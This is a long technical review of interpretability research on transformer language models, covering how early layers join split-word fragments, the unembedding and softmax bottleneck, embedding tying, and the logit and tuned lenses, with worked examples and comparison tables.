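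Busigin and Pinter think joining fragments is not a lookup. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last fragment by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal setting of 1, then declined. They argue that retrieving a discrete entry would have produced a threshold or a step, and that the absence of either rules retrieval out.

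This experiment can't really show that. If the MLP did look up a stored vector $v$ and add it to the stream, scaling would make the stream $h + \alpha v$, which changes smoothly with $\alpha$ however the MLP arrived at $v$. The smooth curve suggests that later layers don't respond to this change in steps, but it is little evidence about the MLP itself. A sharper test would vary the MLP's input, for instance by blending the attention signals from "po" and "err", and check whether the output changes gradually from one word to the other or jumps.

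The words in the experiment may also favour a blend. Llama 2's tokenizer turns "poor" into one token, so "po" and "or" rarely, if ever, appeared in training as a spelling of it, and the model is unlikely to have a stored entry for that pair. If a tokenizer splits "mathematician" into "mathemat" and "ician", those tokens would occur together thousands of times in training, and a model could well have learned a dedicated response to the pair. A model could therefore blend the fragments of some words and have stored entries for others.

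The two groups' views are also closer than the dispute suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors into a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. The groups still disagree about whether each fragment pair has something like its own entry, which neither has tested.

Busigin and Pinter place the main joining step in layer 1, while Kaplan and colleagues can identify most split words only from about layer 8. Both can be right, because their tests measure different things. A patch at layer 1 or 2 succeeds if the state contains enough information for the remaining thirty-odd blocks to complete the word. The embedding comparison succeeds only once the state itself is closer to that word's embedding than to any of the 32,000 others, which we should expect to happen later.

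### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter extended the pairs to words of up to six fragments that differ only in the first fragment, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". This time they patched the whole hidden state at the last fragment and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, this was layer 2 for words of two fragments and layer 6 for words of six. The third fragment added about three layers, and each fragment after that added less than one layer.

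The distance the information has to travel matters, as well as the number of fragments. When two three-fragment words differ in the middle fragment, the patch reaches 80% at layer 3, but when they differ in the first fragment, it doesn't reach 80% until layer 5.

Part of the information about the first fragment reaches the end of the word in steps, through the middle fragments. Busigin and Pinter patched in the opposite direction, inserting states from a failed run into a successful one at the middle fragments. The tokens there are the same in both runs, so the patch can corrupt only what those positions have picked up from the first fragment. Canonicity at the end of the word fell, so the last position had depended on that information. Each middle position mattered during a window of two or three layers, which came about one layer later with each fragment along the word.

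Corrupting all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by at most 9% for three-fragment words and 21% for five-fragment words. In five-fragment words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting one position at a time, so the relays are partly redundant. Each test corrupted only one layer, so it understates the relays' combined effect over several layers. Still, most of the canonicity remained even after the largest drop, so a good deal of the information probably reaches the last fragment directly. This is what one would expect from the sub-joiner head in Pythia 2.8B, which attends strongly to the first fragment.

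*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), which uses detokenization to choose new vocabulary items, reports that models tend to form representations of a word's prefixes before that of the full word. This is unsurprising, because the causal mask hides later tokens. At the token "ipa", for example, the only part of the word available to the model is "anticipa".

### Why some models need more layers

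Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention transmitted information from the first fragment and an MLP's contribution peaked in the same layers or just after, but the depth varied a great deal between models. The table gives the first layer at which a patch at the last fragment closed 80% of the gap.

| Model | Blocks | Position | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
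|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | RoPE | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | RoPE | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | RoPE | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | learned | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | learned | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
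| OPT 1.3B | 24 | learned | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise this as 1 to 5 layers for models with RoPE and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. The groups do not overlap, and no other property they list separates them. Model size doesn't, since the three Pythia models have identical depths although the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus but are in different groups. Position encoding is the obvious candidate, but with only twelve models, several from the same family, some unlisted difference could be responsible.

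They suggest this is because joining requires a head that attends precisely to the preceding position. With RoPE, the attention score depends directly on the distance between tokens, so a head in layer 1 can do this in one step. A model with learned positions first has to compute from two tokens' absolute positions that they are adjacent, which would spread the work over several layers. The researchers say they have not tested this explanation.

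BLOOM doesn't fit the idea neatly. Its position method, ALiBi, also makes attention scores depend on distance, and on two-fragment words BLOOM is only slightly slower than the RoPE models. But on four-fragment words it takes until layer 17 of 30, proportionally later than any other model in the table. Busigin and Pinter attribute this to ALiBi encoding distance less sharply. One likely reason is that ALiBi's penalty is zero for the current token, so by itself it always scores the current position above the previous one, whereas RoPE allows a head to attend most strongly to the token exactly one position back.

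Kamoda and colleagues supply relevant evidence from the other end, by examining GPT-2 small without running it. In block 0, the input at position $i$ is just the token's embedding $e_i$ plus the position vector $p_i$, so one can write a head's raw attention score directly in terms of the weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

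Here $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from the query's bias, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term with $e_i W e_j^\top$ measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of position. One can compute it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

In the eighth of the twelve heads, "iens" attends most to "sap" out of all 50,257 tokens, forming "sapiens", and second most to "Al", forming "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested whether each head ranks the tokens that often precede a given token in real text above those that rarely do. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The eighth head averaged 0.88. Some other heads scored below chance, including one in which tokens mostly attend to copies of themselves.

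The terms with $p_i$ and $p_j$ show how GPT-2 handles distance. One rises steadily towards later positions, another oscillates, and their sum favours nearby tokens. On real text, the eighth head's attention at position 500 matched this prediction well, with most of its weight on the nearest tokens. So GPT-2 already has a usable preference for nearby tokens in its first block, which is evidence against the idea that models with learned positions need several layers to work out which tokens are close. But the preference is spread over several neighbours, so these models may still need several layers to isolate exactly one.

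In GPT-2, then, the first block has a head that finds the right partner for a fragment, while in Llama 2 7B the joining starts in the second. These findings do not contradict each other, because the GPT-2 analysis covers only what the head attends to, and not whether the information it copies affects the word that emerges. In the larger GPT-2 models it apparently has little effect at first. Busigin and Pinter report that patching the entire state after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap in GPT-2 Large and in GPT-2 XL, compared with 60.5% in Llama 2 7B. (GPT-2 small was not among their twelve models, and with a third as many blocks as GPT-2 Large it may do the work earlier.)

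A head that attends to likely partners nearby should do so only when there is something to join. "Jackson", for example, is a complete word and doesn't need a partner. Kamoda and colleagues also say they do not know what switches the mechanism off in such cases.

### Spotting a failed join early

If a model does most of the joining in its first few layers, those layers should also show whether the joining has worked. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the hidden states at the last fragment in each group, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for a probe. They scored each new split by how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

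A probe using states from layer 2 of Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random successful split above a random failed one. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

These numbers somewhat overstate how well the probe works, because leaving out the middle 60% of splits removes all the hard cases. The probe could also be learning to recognise certain endings, since splits that end in a single letter like "n" or "d" may tend to fail whatever comes before. Busigin and Pinter made sure that no word appeared in both the training and test data, but the same ending can appear in both. Endings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the identity of the last fragment is there from the start, while the probe's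 accuracy climbs until about the layer where the patches take effect.

### From words to names

Names of several words pose the same problem, since neither "Star" nor "Wars" alone means the films. Feucht and colleagues ran their probes on the subjects of 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 7B completes correctly. They found that token information fades at the last token of a name, as it does at the last fragment of a word, but not at the name's earlier tokens. In GPT-2 small, the same head that pairs "iens" with "sap" also pairs "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", in that order. Both findings suggest that early layers treat names and split words in much the same way.

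Ghandeharioun and colleagues traced the name "Alexander the Great" through the layers with the copying method that Kaplan and colleagues later used for words. They took the hidden state at the name's last token from each layer, inserted it into a separate prompt, and had the model generate a description of what it stood for. States from the lowest layers produced "Great Britain", later ones produced "the Great Depression", and still later ones produced "Alexander the Great". One might guess the first two descriptions from the word "Great" alone, so at those layers the information about "Alexander" had either not reached the last token or was not in a form that the remaining blocks could use.

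The method tends to make resolution look earlier than it is, because the blocks above the insertion point still run and can add knowledge of their own. They might be able to identify the king from a state that contained only "Alexander" and "Great" as separate pieces. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the model's output shows what later computation can get out of a state, which may be more than the state contains. The same caution applies to the 64% of words that Llama 2 could repeat.

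Busigin and Pinter tested only split words and ordinary word pairs, so it is unclear whether the three heads in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B also join names. A name like "Star Wars" resembles both. It consists of complete words, like "the cat", and layer 1 attention made little difference for such pairs. But its last token does not suggest its meaning, which is also true of "po" and "or". If the heads respond specifically to fragments, names made of whole words would have to be joined some other way, perhaps a few layers higher.

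## How is the final vector turned into a score for every token?

Once the early layers have joined "mathemat" and "ician", later positions can draw on the result through attention. At the end of "The mathematician proved the", the last block leaves a single vector $h$ at the second "the", and from it the model has to get a probability for "theorem" and for every other token. It computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,N(h)),$$

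where $N$ is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token.

In Llama, $N$ is RMSNorm:

$$N(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}.$$

RMSNorm divides each number by the vector's root mean square, then multiplies it by a learned gain $g_i$. The gains are the same for every input, so one can multiply them into the columns of $W_U$ in advance and leave only the division. In GPT-2 and Pythia, $N$ is LayerNorm, which also adds a learned shift $b$ at the end. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, the shift adds $u_w \cdot b$ to that token's logit in every context.

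The logit itself is a dot product, $z_w = u_w \cdot N(h)$. Llama 2 7B computes 32,000 of them at each position, each over 4,096 numbers. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives 1,024 to 16,384 as the usual range for the width and 50,000 to 300,000 for the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b.$$

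Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing.

For example, with a width of three, tokens A, B and C, and no gains, let $h = (3, 4, 0)$. The mean square of $h$ is $25/3$, its square root is about 2.89, and $N(h)$ is about $(1.04, 1.39, 0)$.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 1.04 | 2.83 | 0.39 |
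| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1.39 | 4.00 | 0.56 |
| C | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.04 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The third dimension adds nothing directly to any token's score, because every row of this unembedding has a zero there. A number in that place could change the probabilities only by making $h$ longer, so that the normalisation shrinks the other two numbers. Some neurons in the last blocks of real models do affect the probabilities in this way.

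### What the last vector has to get right

Doubling $h$ to $(6, 8, 0)$ gives the same probabilities, because normalisation always sets the vector's length to $\sqrt{d}$ before the gains are applied. That length is 1.73 in the example and 64 in Llama 2 7B. The model can therefore make its prediction more confident only by changing the final vector's direction, not its length.

The best direction for a token usually differs from the direction of its own row. If $h$ points along A's row, A gets a probability of 0.83. With $h = (2, -1, 0)$, A gets 0.87, because tilting away from B's row lowers B's logit more than A's. No vector does better with these three rows. In a real model, the last blocks have to produce a direction that is right relative to tens of thousands of rows at once.

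The space of final vectors can be divided into regions, one for each token that could get the highest score. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) plots a flat slice of this space for Qwen-2 0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The final vector for "The quick brown fox" lies in the region for "jumps", and the one for "https://" lies in the region for "www".

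Some tokens may have no region. Suppose the example had another token with the row $(0, 0.5, 0)$. This row is a weighted average of the other three (half of B's plus a quarter each of A's and C's), so the token's logit is the same weighted average of theirs and can never be the highest. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states the general condition that a token can never be the most likely if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages. This seems to matter little in practice, since *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) cites work from 2022 that found such tokens only rarely in trained language models.

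The rows also encode how common each token is. According to *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024), the logarithm of a token's average output probability varies roughly linearly along one direction shared by the whole vocabulary. Shifting the rows along this direction raised or lowered the average probabilities. This may be because final vectors have a component in common, which raises the scores of frequent tokens regardless of context.

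### The limit on rank

Leaving the third dimension unused costs nothing with three tokens, but it does with four. Add a token D with the row $(0, -1, 0)$. Whatever $h$ is, the logits of A and C now add up to zero, and so do those of B and D. It follows that

$$p_A\,p_C = p_B\,p_D$$

in every context. Now take a context where A and C each come next half the time and B and D never do. The model can't represent this. If it gives A and C equal probabilities, neither can exceed 0.25. But if the rows for A and C had a 1 in the third place and those for B and D a −1, the constraint would disappear, and $h = (0, 0, 1)$ would give A and C 0.48 each.

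GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens, so it must have a great many constraints of this kind. To count them, stack the normalised final vectors of $C$ contexts into a matrix $H$ with $C$ rows and $d$ columns. The logits are then

$$L = H\,W_U^\top, \qquad \text{rank}(L) \le d,$$

which means that the logits for every context, however many there are, combine the same $d$ patterns over the vocabulary. Going from logits to log-probabilities subtracts one number per context from all tokens alike. That adds at most one more pattern, so the log-probabilities have rank at most $d+1$.

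*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concluded that if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above $d+1$, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good the blocks underneath are. The paper named this the softmax bottleneck and proposed that natural language has a high rank. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which is what most of the later argument is about.

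### When does the limit hurt?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether this limit matters in *Why do small language models underperform?* They froze several pretrained models and trained new unembedding matrices of restricted rank on their final vectors. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. This suggests that the limit matters in models like GPT-2 small but makes little difference to Llama 2 7B.

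The smaller models in the Pythia family are known to get worse late in training. In the version with 160 million parameters, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% at the best checkpoint to 73.4% at the last. At about the time performance dropped, the final vectors began to point in similar directions and the unembedding matrix changed abruptly. The matrix had been using its dimensions more and more evenly, as one would expect if it were running short of them, but then a few dimensions became dominant. The timing fits the bottleneck explanation, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of models that also differ in depth and total size.

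To estimate how many dimensions the final vector needs, Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each four-token sequence in several collections of text, then measured how well a lower-rank matrix could approximate the resulting table of probabilities. About 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

That estimate probably overstates what a model needs, because a table of probabilities can have a far higher rank than the logits behind it. If there are as many contexts as tokens, each with a different, certain continuation, the table has rank $V$, the size of the vocabulary. But two dimensions are enough to approximate it to any precision, by arranging the token rows around a circle, pointing each context's vector at its own token, and making the rows very long. Godey and Artzi prove a similar result for the general case,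 that a model of width two can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derive bounds for the top $m$ tokens and find that even a random unembedding matrix can get their probabilities right for fairly large $m$.

These proofs show that suitable vectors exist, but the vectors may be impractical. With 50,257 tokens evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine between neighbouring directions is about $1 - 8 \times 10^{-9}$. For a token's logit to exceed its neighbours' by 10, the product of the lengths of its row and the final vector would have to exceed a billion.

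Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the hypothesis about natural language on real text. He counted which tokens came next in about 84,000 contexts from the Pile, the corpus that Pythia was trained on. He then fitted logits of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia 2.8B, to these counts without using a transformer, so the 2,560 numbers for each context could be chosen freely. The fit matched the counts far better than any of the trained Pythia models did, including the largest. For these contexts, the trained models' errors must therefore come mostly from something other than the rank.

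Izzo warns that 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions Pythia makes in training, and that the result may not hold for larger samples. Many of the longer contexts probably also have only one recorded continuation, which makes them easy to fit with a low rank, as the circle shows.

### Does it hurt training instead?

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does its damage during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $y$ has a 1 for the token that really came next and zeros elsewhere. To reach the blocks below, it has to pass back through the unembedding:

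$$\nabla_{N(h)} = W_U^\top (p - y).$$

In the backward pass, the output layer reduces a gradient of $V$ numbers to one of $d$ numbers. In measurements on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm was lost at this step.

This loss is less serious than it sounds. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original, and the surviving part still has between 14% and 31% of the original length. The lost part consists of changes to the logits that no change to $h$ could have produced while $W_U$ stayed the same, and the gradient that the blocks receive is exact.

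Limiting the rank of the unembedding slowed learning in an experiment by Godey and Artzi. They trained eight models, each with six blocks, a width of 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters, and varied only the rank of the unembedding, from 32 to the full 4,096. The full-rank model needed about 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. Each doubling of the rank helped, and even the last, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average score on downstream tests by 0.55.

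This exceeds the threshold of about 1,000 from the experiments on frozen models. A narrow output layer may also affect what the blocks below it learn, which would explain the difference, since the blocks in a frozen model are already trained. But restricting the rank also limits which distributions the models can express, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Godey and Artzi made up a language in which every text is one symbol repeated over and over. A small transformer with a width of 576 can express it perfectly for any number of symbols. In training, it learned the language well with 1,024 symbols and badly with 131,072, at every learning rate they tried. I would expect some of this difference even without a bottleneck, because they kept the amount of text fixed. Each symbol appeared only about 300 times in the larger language, 128 times less often than in the smaller one.

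Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, compared output layers on a model with 142 million parameters. If rank were the main problem at that size, any layer that lifts the limit should help. One candidate is a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several distributions from transformed copies of the final vector and takes their weighted average. The average can exceed the rank limit, but with two components it raised the validation loss from 2.807 to 2.824. (Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, did improve, from 66 to 53.)

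Their own design uses two tables. The input embedding is the average of a token's two rows, and the output is a weighted average of the distributions that the two tables produce from the same final vector. This lowered the loss to 2.787. Across four architectures and three sizes, the design beat a single tied table in 11 of 12 comparisons, with one training run for each model. In the standard architecture, the gain was 0.029 at 142 million parameters and 0.009 at 1 billion. The larger gain in the narrower 142-million-parameter model fits a rank limit, but the failure of the plain mixture suggests that rank is only part of the reason.

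### How many outputs are possible?

Meyer and colleagues derive a different limit, which comes from finite precision and has nothing to do with rank. It concerns whole sequences under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose the numbers in a prompt's vectors stay within a radius $r$, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than $\varepsilon$. A prompt of $m$ vectors then has at most

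$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

distinguishable versions. Each version leads to one output, while there are $V^n$ possible sequences of length $n$. Some sequences must therefore be out of reach once

$$n > m\,\frac{d\,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}.$$

If each of 4,096 numbers could take 1,000 distinguishable values and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, the threshold would be about 2,700 output tokens per prompt vector.

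To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze several models and optimised the prompt vectors to make each model produce a given text. Success stayed high until the text reached a certain length, then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of prompt vectors. Across seven models, the simplest form of the bound was too loose by a factor of 8 to 20. Accounting for the shape of the space the vectors actually occupy and the unequal sizes of the tokens' regions reduced this factor to between 5 and 11.

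There are only $V^m$ ordinary prompts of $m$ tokens, so they can lead to at most $V^m$ greedy outputs, which is a tighter limit than the bound gives. The bound is more informative for prompts made of arbitrary vectors. It also doesn't rule out any text when the model samples, because softmax gives every token some probability.

### One matrix or two?

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Tying the weights this way improved perplexity in the paper's models, which predated transformers, and cut translation models to less than half their size without harming performance.

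Tying saves $V \times d$ parameters, and how much that matters depends on the size of the model. In Pythia 70M, where the two matrices hold most of the parameters, tying them would remove more than a third of the model. In Pythia 2.8B they hold only 9.2%, as Lopardo and colleagues calculate, and tying would save less than 5%. Designers have mostly followed this arithmetic, as the details that Lopardo and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and *Kronecker Embeddings* give for models released up to 2025 show:

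| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all sizes | |
| Pythia | | all sizes |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B | 8B, 70B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and above |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | | all sizes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | | yes |

Gemma 2 is the clear exception, with tied matrices even at 27 billion parameters.

Whether untying improves a model is less clear. In the 142-million-parameter comparison by Luo and colleagues, the untied model had 27% more parameters but a slightly higher loss, by 0.006, possibly because untied input rows get so little training signal, especially for rare tokens. But Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which separate matrices improved the average score on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. In a very large model, the extra matrix is such a small share of the parameters that even a small benefit would justify it.

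Models learn different input and output matrices when the two are not tied. In the untied OLMo-1B, a token's input and output rows have an average cosine similarity of 0.01, and the best linear map from one matrix to the other raises this only to 0.57. A tied matrix has to serve both roles, and is suited more to the output than to the input.

The lengths of the rows show the same compromise. After 10,000 training steps, the input rows of the untied OLMo-1B were all still about 0.8 to 1.0 long. Its output rows and the tied model's rows were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, and shorter again for the most common tokens. In the unembedding, a longer row makes the token's logit respond more strongly to the final vector. At the input, the extra length has no obvious use, and it gives the token a starting vector that the first block needs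 a larger update to change.

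## At what depth does a hidden state turn from the current token to the next?

The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one, applying the same normalisation and unembedding:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}(W_U\,N(h^{(l)})),$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the state after $l$ blocks have run. At the end of "The mathematician proved the", for example, the lens would show how many blocks have to run before "theorem" overtakes the other candidates, and whether the state decodes to the current token, "the", before that.

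Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens amounts to zero-ablating all the later blocks at once, because the final vector is a sum of block outputs. An intact model never computes the intermediate distributions that the lens produces. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a token that ranks highest at layer 10 may still be overtaken later, and information that later blocks rely on may never reach the top of the ranking.

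### Early guesses in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early guesses were mostly wrong but often sensible. After "an aut", the largest GPT-2's guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". After "with 175", the guess was "million" and later a comma, though the text continued with "billion". By the middle of the stack, GPT-2's final prediction was usually already near the top of the ranking.

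Some predictions appear much later, even ones that seem easy, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few blocks.

It is a little surprising that the lens works. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating the stream at every block. The unembedding matrix would then turn every state but the last into nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate the stream like this. Each block only adds to the stream, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one block to the next. Training also usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours many small changes over a few large ones.

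### A late crossing in Gemma 2

GPT-2's states mostly stop resembling the current token after the first block, so the lens shows no turn from one token to the next deeper in the stack. It does in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with tied embeddings. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, decoded its states on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. The model has 26 blocks and they number the states from 0 to 26, so their numbers count completed blocks. These are the results at three positions in the phrase "musical chord into the":

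| Blocks completed | At "musical" | At "chord" | At "into" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | chord | into |
| 7–9 | musical | chord | AnchorStyles |
| 10 | musical | chords | itself |
| 11–17 | musical | itself | AddTagHelper, lenker |
| 18–20 | musical | into | individual |
| 21–26 | instrument | into | its |

Hidden states up to state 6 mostly decode to the current token. In the middle, many decode to words with no obvious connection to the text, including names from program code. From state 21, they decode to the next token or a plausible alternative, such as "instrument" after "musical". The depth of the change varies by position. For example, "chord" already decodes to "into" at state 18, while "musical" still decodes to itself at state 20.

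Lys and colleagues then took 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and checked at each depth whether the current token or the next one was among the five highest-scoring tokens. They also measured where each state lies between the embeddings of the two tokens:

$$s = \frac{(h - e_{\text{cur}})\cdot(e_{\text{next}} - e_{\text{cur}})}{\lVert e_{\text{next}} - e_{\text{cur}}\rVert^2},$$

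which is 0 at the current token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. They place the transition at around layer 17, about two thirds of the way up. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B show the same kind of transition at different depths.

The figure of 17 would probably be higher on less predictable text, even if the model worked in the same way. The test compares states with the token that actually comes next, so even the last state can match only as often as the model predicts correctly, whereas the embedding matches the current token almost automatically. Comparing states with the model's own final prediction would avoid this dependence on the text's predictability.

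One likely reason Gemma keeps the current token readable for longer than GPT-2 is that it multiplies every embedding by the square root of the model's width (a factor of 48 here) before block 0. The blocks then have to add much more before their output outweighs the embedding. GPT-2 may also be the unusual case, since Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens often returns the current token in more than half of the layers.

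A late transition also appears in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which tracks the probability of a word that the prompt tells a 28-block model not to use. Up to layer 21, the word's probability stayed near zero whether or not the model went on to use it. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but when it failed, the probability kept rising.

### Is the late crossing a flaw?

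Lys and colleagues think so. They argue that the residual stream keeps carrying the current token upwards, where it interferes with predicting the next one. To test this, they trained GPT-2-style models with 12 blocks and 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and weakened the stream at one block:

$$h^{(l+1)} = \alpha\,h^{(l)} + F_l(h^{(l)}),$$

with $\alpha$ above zero, because removing the stream entirely made training worse. In another version, the model learned during training where to weaken the stream.

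On four text benchmarks, where the ordinary model's accuracy ranged from 28% to 39%, a fixed cut added only 0.1 to 0.4 points and the learned version only 0.3 to 0.8. The best place for a fixed cut was the first block, well before the states turn towards the next token. The learned version converged on the last block, which was the second-best place.

These results give little support to the interference account. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks everything in the stream, including the beginnings of the prediction. Because the next step normalises the vector, halving the stream has the same immediate effect as doubling what the block adds. Shrinking the stream at the first block therefore gives that block's output more weight relative to the embedding, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small can do without the raw embedding after the first MLP. Shrinking it at the last block gives the final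 update more weight relative to the rest of the stream.

The current token may also need to stay readable deep in the stack, because later positions draw on it through attention.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works poorly on several models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 blocks, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a variant that runs the last block before decoding. Even where its output is readable, the lens can consistently favour certain tokens regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions for GPT-Neo 2.7B over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's real predictions. The KL divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the same measure between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

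One cause is the constant that later blocks may add to every state. The lens leaves it out, as zero ablation does. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. With those two removed, the drift is smooth.

The tuned lens corrects for both with one learned affine map per layer (a matrix followed by a constant shift):

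$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,N(A_l h + b_l)).$$

The shift $b_l$ stands in for the average of what the later blocks would add, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained each map on about 66 million tokens to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth in the models tested, and its predictions improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B also worked on nearby layers with modestly worse predictions, which suggests that the coordinate system of the hidden states changes gradually.

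Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to measure the depth after which Pythia 12B's top answer to a question no longer changed. On all eleven tasks they report, answers to questions that the model had learned later in training tended to settle at a greater depth, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

### Does the model use what the tuned lens finds?

Like any probe, a learned map could use information that the model never uses, or do some of the predicting itself. Applied to the raw embedding of "Barack", it could learn to output "Obama" before any block has run. Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk by training the map on the model's predictions instead of the true next tokens, so it isn't rewarded for predicting better than the model. But the map could still learn a shortcut to the same prediction.

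Their stronger answer comes from an intervention at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 blocks. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model's hidden state and let the remaining blocks run. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from a different text. The lens's prediction and the model's changed more similarly at later layers, and at every layer the tuned lens matched the model's change somewhat better than the logit lens did.

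This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model also uses, but not that the model has already turned those directions into a prediction at that depth. A feature like "the subject is a mathematician" could affect both the lens's output and the model's, even if only the lens has converted it into a score for "theorem" at that depth.

The map also uses only one position at a time, while the model's remaining blocks can still attend to others. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested this simplification in ELF, a system that first generates a vector for each token and then decodes all the vectors with a full network. An affine map applied to each position separately reproduced 97.17% of the network's token choices. The disagreements were concentrated in numbers and rare words, and the map's text had a worse perplexity,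 about 26.3 compared with 24.7. ELF is a different kind of model, but the test shows that high average agreement can hide systematic errors.

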